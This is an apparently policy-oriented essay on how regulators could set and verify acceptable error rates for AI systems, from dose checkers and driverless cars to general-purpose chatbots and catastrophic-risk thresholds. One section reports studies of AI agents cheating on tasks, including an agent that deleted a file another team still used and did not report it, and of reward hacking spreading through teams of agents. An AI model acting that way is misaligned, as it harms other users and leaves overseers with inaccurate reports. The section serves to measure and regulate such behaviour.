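The dose checker starts with 10,000 errors and ten deaths a year. Halving the errors once prevents five deaths, a benefit valued at £10 million, so the developer must pay for it. The developer stops after four halvings, because a fifth would prevent only about 0.3 deaths, a benefit of roughly £600,000. The scan reader is just as dangerous, but it ends with a higher error rate because it is harder to improve. The appointment assistant stays at 1%, since halving its errors would prevent one death in 200 years.

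A uniform error rate would make spending per death prevented much less equal. If the regulator required 0.5% everywhere, the maker of the appointment assistant would spend £200 million per death prevented. The maker of the dose checker could stop at 0.5%, although halving its error rate again would save lives for £400,000 each.

A regulator who found different error rates in different fields would therefore have to calculate the cost per death prevented under each limit before calling the difference wasteful. The value of preventing a death is uncertain too. Wolff cites American studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, which put it anywhere from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. If two regulators' costs per death prevented differed twofold, their choice of study could easily explain it, but a hundredfold difference would need another justification.

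Choice and control can be good reasons for different error rates, and a shared rule can give them extra weight. HSE does something similar when it sets an upper limit on risk for the public that is ten times stricter than the one for workers. But these reasons don't follow industry boundaries. A hospital may use one AI to give second opinions to patients who ask for them and another to decide which unconscious patient a doctor sees first. The patients in the second case can't refuse, so in that respect they have more in common with job applicants screened by an employer's software than with the other patients. A stricter rule for people who can't refuse would treat the hospital's two systems differently.

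Other differences can't be justified this way. If one medical device has a looser limit than another only because its manufacturer compared it with a weaker older product, that is no reason to give its patients less protection. The regulator should tighten the looser limit to match, unless making the device safer would cost too much.

A price per death doesn't help with systems whose errors deny people jobs or loans. The same rule could still apply, but a regulator would need to know how bad a wrongful rejection is compared with a wrongful acceptance. The German answers suggest that unemployed people and high earners would weigh those errors differently. A labour regulator that regularly hears from both applicants and employers is better placed to decide how much each error should count than a general AI regulator that hears mostly from developers.

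## Whether a system can be shown to meet its limit

Regulators can agree on a limit and the reasons for it and still be unable to tell whether a system meets it. The difficulty depends mostly on how low the limit is. A few hundred test cases can be enough to show that a system meets a limit of 1%, but nobody could run a test long enough to show that it meets a limit of one in a billion per hour.

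### What a clean record proves

The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability p on each test, its chance of getting through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run became very unlikely, and by convention "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives

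p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

| Limit on failures | Failure-free testing needed |
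|---|---|
| 1% | 300 trials |
| 0.1% | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would still fail the test about one time in four. A regulator can allow some failures, but must then require more trials. For a 1% limit, the test needs about 470 trials if one failure is allowed and about 630 if two are.

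Testing can confirm some of the limits in earlier sections but not others. To show that a reactor's shut-off device fails no more than once in 500 demands, engineers need about 1,500 demands without a failure, which they can simulate. Confirming the EU's suggested limit for automated vehicles, one death per 10 million hours, would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Aviation's limit of one in a billion is far too low to confirm by testing. A single rule that weighs harm against cost would therefore produce limits that regulators could test in some fields but not in others, and the limits on the most dangerous failures would be the hardest to test.

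### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than American traffic in 2013, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

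If its cars had a death rate close to that of human drivers, a company would need to drive them 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. It would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

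Waymo has since driven that far. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre y ahora prepara* (2026), it adds about 50 million every quarter. But it did so by putting its cars into service, which exposed the public to the risk while the evidence built up. The 275 million miles are also enough only if they include no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million, which Waymo would reach around the start of 2028 at its present pace. The crash data that Teoh and colleagues used suggest a human rate about twice as high, which would roughly halve these distances.

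Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant result. A typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, it couldn't claim to be safer on this measure, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would also have none over that distance 30% of the time.

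*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as though nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This approach is more realistic, but its conclusion depends on how much confidence was justified at the start. The post still treats the simple calculation as useful for exposing big safety claims that rest on very little evidence.

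### Why testing cannot reach the lowest limits

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure in a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait would average 10 billion hours of operation, which is over a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

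Developers can try to save time by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. For one program, the extended line reached a low enough failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

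Testing faster than real time works better. Butler and Finelli found that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, but many AI systems are closer to the slow case. A program that reads scans can process thousands of stored images in the time a hospital takes to produce a few. Testing is then limited by the number of scans with a known correct diagnosis. For a 0.1% limit, doctors would have to establish the diagnosis for 3,000 scans, which is feasible, but for a limit of one in 10 million they would have to do so for 30 million.

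According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing, if there is no other evidence about it. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours. A tester who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after observing only a thousand must have been almost as confident before the test.

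Airliners are the obvious counterexample, since they have depended on software for decades and are very safe. Strigini (2025) acknowledges this record, and recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood asked how the one-in-a-billion requirement had become a claimed fact in Airbus's sales talk. The record shows that careful engineering works, but airlines built it up in service, and nobody could have measured it before the first flight. It also comes from conventional software, so it can't simply be applied to a neural network.

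### What older industries do instead

Mature industries support very low limits with other evidence, and learned models can use some of it.

Redundancy works well for parts that wear out, but separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli consider three such programs that vote on each answer. If each is wrong once in a million runs and their mistakes are independent, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours. If their mistakes are not independent, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs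 are harder than others for everybody, probably including neural networks.

A more promising arrangement pairs a complicated system with a very simple one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains why the failure rate of such a pair is easy to calculate. Suppose a learned model misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the simple back-up contains no faults at all. In the worst case, a faulty back-up fails every time the model does, so the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Engineers may multiply the two probabilities because whether the back-up contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular input is. But the design only works where a simple rule can recognise the danger. It suits a reactor, which a few lines of code can shut down when the pressure gets too high, but not tumour detection, because nobody can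 write a simple rule that recognises a tumour.

Engineers also calculate a machine's failure rate from the known rates of its parts. A neural network has no parts with their own failure rates, but engineers can treat the whole network as one component of a car or a hospital system and use its measured error rate. British nuclear guidelines took a cautious version of this approach in the early 1990s. They did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to rely on other equipment to reach it.

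Process rules, such as aviation's development assurance, also apply to learned models, but a good process is weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we know nothing else about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The methods for assuring neural networks are new, so few have even ten successes at demanding limits.

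The last method is monitoring in service, which suits AI quite well because software can log every decision. A regulator can also limit how many people are at risk while the evidence builds up. If a tool has handled 3,000 cases without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its serious error rate, so we should expect at most about three serious errors in the next 3,000 cases. That may be tolerable for a tool that recommends acne creams, but not for one whose failure could bring down an airliner.

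### Certifying a system by statistical test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a test designed for neural networks. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without giving a numerical limit or a way to check compliance. Under their proposal, a public authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it, such as how much glare or noise a camera image may contain. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. A developer or an outside inspector then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper estimate of its failure probability is within the limit.

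This procedure is the same for every sector but lets the limit vary, so sector regulators and supporters of a single principle could both use it. It separates the value judgement from the measurement and requires the authority to publish its choice before the results are known. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the network. RoMA starts with an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a formula gives the probability that the network will misclassify an altered copy, even if it misclassified none in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process for a random selection of inputs,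 averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that has to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among sun glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often a car would meet it. The developer would then test the system on altered pictures of pedestrians. If it failed at some angles of glare, the developer could retrain the network on those. Levy and Perl tested no real braking system and report no failure rate for one.

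The limit Levy and Perl chose is also far beyond what their method can support. gRoMA's margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They say a developer can use it to calculate the required sample in advance, but they don't give the figure. At the 99% confidence they suggest, the sample would be about 2.3 billion billion pictures, even if the network made no errors. For a 1% limit it would be about 23,000, which is practical. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

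The bell curve is meant to reduce testing, but for very low limits it has to be accurate about six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of a few thousand copies will contain almost nothing beyond four, so checking that the scores look normal gives very little evidence about the curve at six. When researchers compared RoMA with exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the results differed by less than 1%. That is close enough for a limit of several per cent, but it doesn't show that RoMA is accurate enough for a limit of one in a billion.

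The assumption that scores follow a bell curve often failed for language models when testers changed random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, even after a mathematical correction. In one check, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count, but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of inputs until the assumption holds, for example by swapping words for others with similar meanings. The authority would then have a valid certificate, but for slightly different inputs from the ones it wanted to check. A hospital, for example, would learn little from a test on synonyms about how the system handles patients' typing errors.

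A more basic gap is that the test starts only from inputs the network already gets right. A braking system that missed 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still earn a certificate if it was stable on the other 95%. So a regulator would also need an ordinary accuracy test, and the rule of three applies again there.

The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. RoMA treats failures as natural accidents, as aviation does with broken parts. Suppose one in a million versions of a fraudulent payment gets past a bank's detector. Honest customers would never notice, but a criminal could automate attempts until one got through. For systems that people have a reason to fool, the share of random inputs that fail is the wrong measure, and regulators need testers who try to break the system on purpose.

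### When the system or its surroundings change

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update, or when the system's range of uses changes. They also suggest a monitor that detects conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and stops the car safely.

Retesting takes little work when the limit is loose. A developer that updates a scan reader every month can run each version on the same 3,000 checked scans, though it should replace some of them so that it doesn't end up tuning the program to the test. Retesting is much harder for driverless cars. Waymo would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles at its present pace, so if every update reset the count, a company that updated its software more often than that would never finish.

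Carrying over all the old evidence isn't safe either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to be sure it hasn't. They also warn that a program's reliability in one place does not predict its reliability in another. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's reply to the general worry is that its safety record has held up as it has added airports and more complex areas. This record is reasonable evidence about similar changes, but not about snow or unmapped country lanes.

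A regulator could ask for more evidence for larger changes to a self-driving system. For a small update, the company would rerun every past failure and near miss in simulation, then release the new version to a few cars before the rest. A new type of road or a redesigned model would need its own limit on the number of cars until they had driven enough miles under the new conditions. The regulator would still have to judge which changes are small, which is difficult with a neural network because retraining it to fix one mistake can change its outputs in other situations.

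## Whether a limit can be set for general-purpose AI

A regulator testing a program that reads medical scans knows what the program is for and can collect scans with a known diagnosis. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may write a birthday poem, tell a parent how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and sort job applications for a company. The cost-of-errors formula requires a base rate and the costs of the two kinds of mistake, which differ for each task. Parity requires a comparison with a person who does the same job, and no one person does all three.

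Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that general-purpose models don't fit easily into one category, whether a country sorts AI by sector, as Britain does, or by level of risk, as the EU does. Companies also have a reason to game the categories, because systems classed as low-risk face fewer rules.

### A thousand harms a day

If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million harms somebody, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year. But a person who asked it ten questions a day would get a harmful answer about once in 270 years, so few users would see anything wrong with the rate.

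A regulator could instead cap each chatbot's total harms. A cap of 100 a day would require this chatbot to give no more than one harmful answer in 10 million, and the developer would have to halve that rate every time use doubled. But ten smaller chatbots, each giving 100 million answers a day, could all meet the cap with a rate of one in a million, and together they would harm 1,000 people a day. If the large chatbot was the safest, the cap might also push its users towards a less safe one. ALARP sets no such cap, since the duty to take precautions grows with the number of users.

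The mixture of uses is harder to deal with. Suppose the regulator allows one wrong answer in 10,000, and two million of the billion daily answers are about drug doses. If the limit applies to each kind of answer separately, the chatbot is allowed 200 wrong doses a day. If it applies to all answers together, the chatbot is allowed 100,000 mistakes a day, and all of them could be about doses, which would make one dose in 20 wrong.

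Tightening the limit to one in 10 million would reduce the allowed wrong doses to about one every five days, but the developer would have to meet the same limit for poems. To show that it had, by the rule of three, people would have to agree on what counts as an error in a poem and then check 30 million poems without finding one.

### People in crisis

OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a crisis line, but people in crisis talk to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), which makes at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit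 or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A regulator would therefore get a very different number by setting a limit per message rather than per user.

OpenAI counted a response as an error if it fell short of the company's own description of good behaviour, which includes pointing the person to a crisis helpline. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, its new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that such errors had fallen by 65% in real use.

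OpenAI did not publish the error rate in real use, so outsiders can't tell how many people got a bad response. If 1% of those 1.2 million people used to get a bad response each week, a 65% cut would reduce the number from 12,000 to 4,200. If 0.1% did, it would fall from 1,200 to 420. The 9% failure rate on the tests doesn't show the rate in real use, because OpenAI picked conversations in which the model was likely to fail, and warned that the results don't represent ordinary traffic.

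These conversations are also hard to count because they are rare. In a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 495 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so only one flag in 21 would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

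Experts didn't always agree on what counted as an error, either. Clinicians who rated the same responses as desirable or undesirable gave the same rating 71–77% of the time. A regulator couldn't enforce a 1% limit on undesirable responses if two qualified judges disagree about one response in four. It could enforce a limit on much more obvious failures, such as giving someone instructions for suicide, since clinicians would presumably agree about nearly all of those.

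Still, OpenAI picked one dangerous use out of all its traffic, estimated how common it was and measured whether the model was improving. A regulator could require the same for other dangerous uses and insist on seeing the actual error rates.

### One flaw, many people

An AI's mistakes, like accidents at a factory, can kill people one at a time or all at once. Suppose 1,000 people rely on an AI for medical advice, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being killed by a mistake. On average one person dies each year, and the chance that ten or more die in the same year is about one in nine million. Now suppose the AI's only dangerous mistake is a single flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surfacing in any year and would kill all 1,000 people. The average is still one death a year, but on an F–N curve the risk from the flaw would be five times HSE's published limit for accidents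 that kill 50 or more people.

Using several companies' models would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

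A second model is a weaker check on the first when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a clinic puts 10,000 questions to two models and both are wrong on 200. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the clinic will see 120 matching mistakes, compared with about 67 if each model had picked at random among three wrong answers. A regulator who set a separate error limit for each developer would miss this, because every model could be within its limit while most of the market shared the same flaw.

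### Cheating rates with no pass mark

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, began to publish how often models cheat when they work as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

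Gray Swan ranks the models but doesn't set a pass mark, and neither does any regulator. A customer who chose a limit of 5% couldn't tell from the test whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 meets it. The model cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The average also depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all 25. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would find the first model useless and the second tolerable.

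The acceptable rate also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that completes 1,000 tasks a week would cheat about eight times a week. If it drafts meeting notes, its owner might accept that. An agent that can delete other people's files needs either a much lower rate or a person who approves every deletion.

Agents may also cheat far more in teams than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

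A pass mark set for a single agent could therefore be far too lenient for a team. The experiments were designed to study cheating, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary work, but a company that runs agents in teams should at least test them in teams.

### Numbers that the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on errors. It covers "high-risk" systems, which are either systems with listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, or products (or their safety components) that already need an independent check under EU product-safety law, such as MRI scanners.

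Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to reduce the system's risks until it judges the remaining risk "acceptable". Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Neither article gives a number, but Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they have set in advance. Every high-risk system should therefore have a numerical limit, but the provider chooses it and, in most cases, also assesses whether the system complies.

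*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the threshold. It illustrates each with AI that looks for melanoma.

The first two choices can hide the errors that matter most. The F1-score, a popular measure, combines the share of melanomas that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A system that finds 90 of 100 melanomas, with 60% of its alarms right, has an F1-score of 0.72. So does a system that finds 60 of them, with 90% of its alarms right. The first misses 10 cancers and raises 60 false alarms, while the second misses 40 cancers and raises about seven. A rule requiring a score of at least 0.7 would pass both, though few patients would consider them equally good.

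The choice of test data matters because melanoma can look different on different people. Developers often make sure that a test set has the right share of women and of each ethnic group, but it may still contain very few black women. If there were only ten, one more mistake would lower a reported accuracy of 90% for that group to 80%.

The threshold depends on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare a system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients with one that supports family doctors who see everybody else. The first should outperform dermatologists, but lower performance may be enough for the second. They conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" for uses as varied as those the Act covers.

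They make a strong case against a uniform number but a much weaker one against a uniform rule, since a rule like ALARP would also have given the two melanoma systems different thresholds. The word "appropriate" doesn't specify which considerations a provider should weigh against each other. A provider also only has to explain a choice it was largely free to make, whereas a company under ALARP has to prove its case. The paperwork is still useful because providers must justify their metrics and report accuracy for particular groups of people, which gives an inspector something to challenge.

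### Waiting for the standards

EU product laws usually leave the details to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but the law presumes that those that do are complying. The standard on accuracy was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but not to set an acceptable error rate, because standards bodies usually avoid questions about values and experts in most fields don't agree on what rate is acceptable. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but it isn't clear whether anyone is working on them.

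In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that gives companies more time to comply with the EU's AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The rules for AI built into products that sector laws already cover will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus also reduces some of the overlap with those sector laws. For example, machinery makers will mainly have to follow the EU's machinery rules instead of two sets of requirements.

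So for machinery, the EU has moved back towards limits by sector. Elsewhere, it is still unsettled how accurate is accurate enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and says that Brussels has only gained time. People who think the Act demands too little could make the same criticism, since a later deadline doesn't clarify what "appropriate" means.

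In its request for standards, the Commission defined accuracy as a system's ability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", but general-purpose chatbots aren't designed for one task. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that the accuracy duty in Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, while the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A separate EU code deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models. A dosing tool that counts as a medical device may therefore have to meet Article 15, while a chatbot that recommends far more doses, to people who never asked a doctor, may not.

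The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) declined to set an acceptable level of risk in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), because the right level depends on the application. It leaves the choice to companies, industries and lawmakers, and suggests separate profiles for fields such as finance and healthcare. It also says that companies should stop developing a system whose risks are unacceptable, but doesn't define "unacceptable". This approach is reasonable for voluntary guidance, but it gives little help to the developer of a general-purpose model, which has hundreds of applications.

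### A floor for the model and a limit for each use

One answer is to set limits in two layers. The developer would have to keep the model within a few limits that apply to every use, and each dangerous use would have its own additional limit.

The first layer should cover only errors that are harmful whatever the model is doing. Encouraging suicide belongs there, because a person can mention suicide to a homework helper or a shopping assistant. So does claiming to have finished a task that the model didn't do. Wrong drug doses don't belong, because a tax adviser built on the same model can decline to discuss them. If regulators kept adding errors to this layer, they would end up with a single limit that is too strict for most uses. Companies might also treat meeting the first layer's limits as proof that a model is safe for everything, much as British engineers turned HSE's guideline figures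 into targets.

Sector regulators could set the second layer. A medicines regulator might require that no more than one dose in 10,000 be wrong, whether it comes from a specialised tool or a general chatbot. To show that it met the limit, a developer would need pharmacists to check 30,000 answers without finding a mistake. That is a lot of work, but far easier than checking 30 million poems. The regulator would have to look at what people use a chatbot for. Otherwise, a developer could escape the limit with a notice saying that its answers aren't medical advice. Ziosi and colleagues want risk managers to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but they describe the methods for doing this as immature.

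A fair objection to setting a limit for each use is that it multiplies the cost of compliance. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A company that built 20 such tools on one model would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000. The company could share some of the testing across tools, and a regulator could start by setting limits for uses where errors are both common and serious, and set none for uses such as writing poems. Another objection is privacy, because a developer that counts errors on medical questions has to sort through people's conversations about their health, even if software does most of the sorting.

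### Dividing the duties

The AI Act requires the provider of a system to write instructions, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow them and monitor how it performs. This division of responsibility works well for an MRI scanner, because the manufacturer knows what hospitals will do with it.

Setting a limit works less well when a hospital builds its own tool on a general-purpose model. Under the Act, whoever turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the accuracy duty. The model's developer must give the new provider documentation, but the new provider has no control over how the developer trains or updates the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that the roles are often blurred, since one firm may both build a model and sell products based on it, and customers may retrain the model. There is no standard way to list who depends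 on whom, or who is responsible for what.

Suppose a hospital allows at most one wrong dose per 10,000 doses to reach a patient. It uses a model that gets one dose in 200 wrong. A check against a drug database catches 95% of these errors, and a pharmacist catches 80% of the rest, so about one wrong dose per 20,000 gets through. Then the developer releases an update that writes better prose but gets one dose in 50 wrong. The rate rises to one per 5,000, twice the hospital's limit, although the hospital has changed nothing. The actual rate could be higher, because a pharmacist who has seen months of correct doses may check less carefully.

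The hospital should choose the limit and design the checks, since it knows its patients and staff. Only the developer can fix the model, and it can test common tasks once for thousands of customers. It should therefore publish the model's error rates on those tasks, warn customers before an update and keep the old version available long enough for them to retest. A developer that sells directly to the public has both sets of duties, because there is no deployer in between.

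Some errors will escape both hospitals and the developer unless somebody collects reports. Suppose a model always gives the wrong dose for one rare drug, and each of 1,000 hospitals prescribes that drug once a year. Every hospital would record one mistake a year and stay within its limit. The developer might hear nothing, since few hospitals would report a single error that a pharmacist had caught. A regulator that received all 1,000 reports would see that the model was repeating the same mistake.

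## Whether frontier AI needs a single limit on catastrophic risk

A medicines regulator can limit how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong, but it has no power over the chance that somebody will use the same model to make a biological weapon. No other sector regulator is well placed to limit that chance either. An engineered pandemic would kill people who had never used the model, many of them in countries where its developer has no customers. The risk also depends on a few decisions by a handful of companies, such as whether to release a new model. So people who want each sector to set its own error limits can also support a single limit on catastrophic risk.

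Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already accept catastrophic risks without saying so. If releasing a model raises the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon by 0.01%, the company has accepted that increase, even if nobody there calculated it. A risk threshold would state the limit in advance, which matters because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong motive to decide that its risk is acceptable. It would also help the company divide its safety budget between dangers, and let the company replace one safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stayed below the limit.

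### From a limit on risk to a test score

A developer can test whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, but not how likely the model is to cause a pandemic. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the risk threshold to set capability thresholds, which identify the abilities that are too dangerous without extra safeguards.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a tolerable level of risk, for example a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then describe how the damage could happen and estimate the probability of each step. They use these estimates to work out which test score signals danger and how well the safeguards must work if a model reaches that score.

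Suppose a government says that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Experts estimate that ten groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone. With help from a model that can pass a certain test of laboratory planning, each group's chance would be 1 in 1,000. The model would then add

10 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.9 percentage points

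which is nine times the limit. A pass on the test is the capability threshold, and a model that passes needs safeguards that stop about 89% of the groups from getting help. If a later model raised each group's chance to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99%.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

The main objection to this method is that nobody knows how many groups would try. In the example, that one number changes the result completely:

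| Groups trying each year | Risk the model adds without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 points | none |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 89% |
| 100 | about 9 points | 99% |

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain that the methods engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown work poorly for general-purpose models, whose failures nobody can list in advance. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to estimate such risks, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

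Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and should require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can study past attacks and the buildings they cover, so their estimates are probably better than any for AI. But Carpenter is right that people can act on a rough estimate. A regulator using the table above could require safeguards that stop 99% of the groups, which would be enough for up to about 100 attempts a year.

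*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives similar advice. It recommends thresholds with a margin of safety that covers the uncertainty, and prefers "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones after a disaster. The drawback is that if only one group a year would really try, the developer would have paid for strict safeguards and turned away some legitimate biologists unnecessarily.

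The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the industry's case for relying on capability thresholds for now. It argues that capabilities are easier to measure than risk and indicate danger better than the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU uses to identify models that may need extra rules. The forum represents the companies that would have to obey a risk limit, so it has a stake in the question, but Koessler and colleagues make the same point about measurement.

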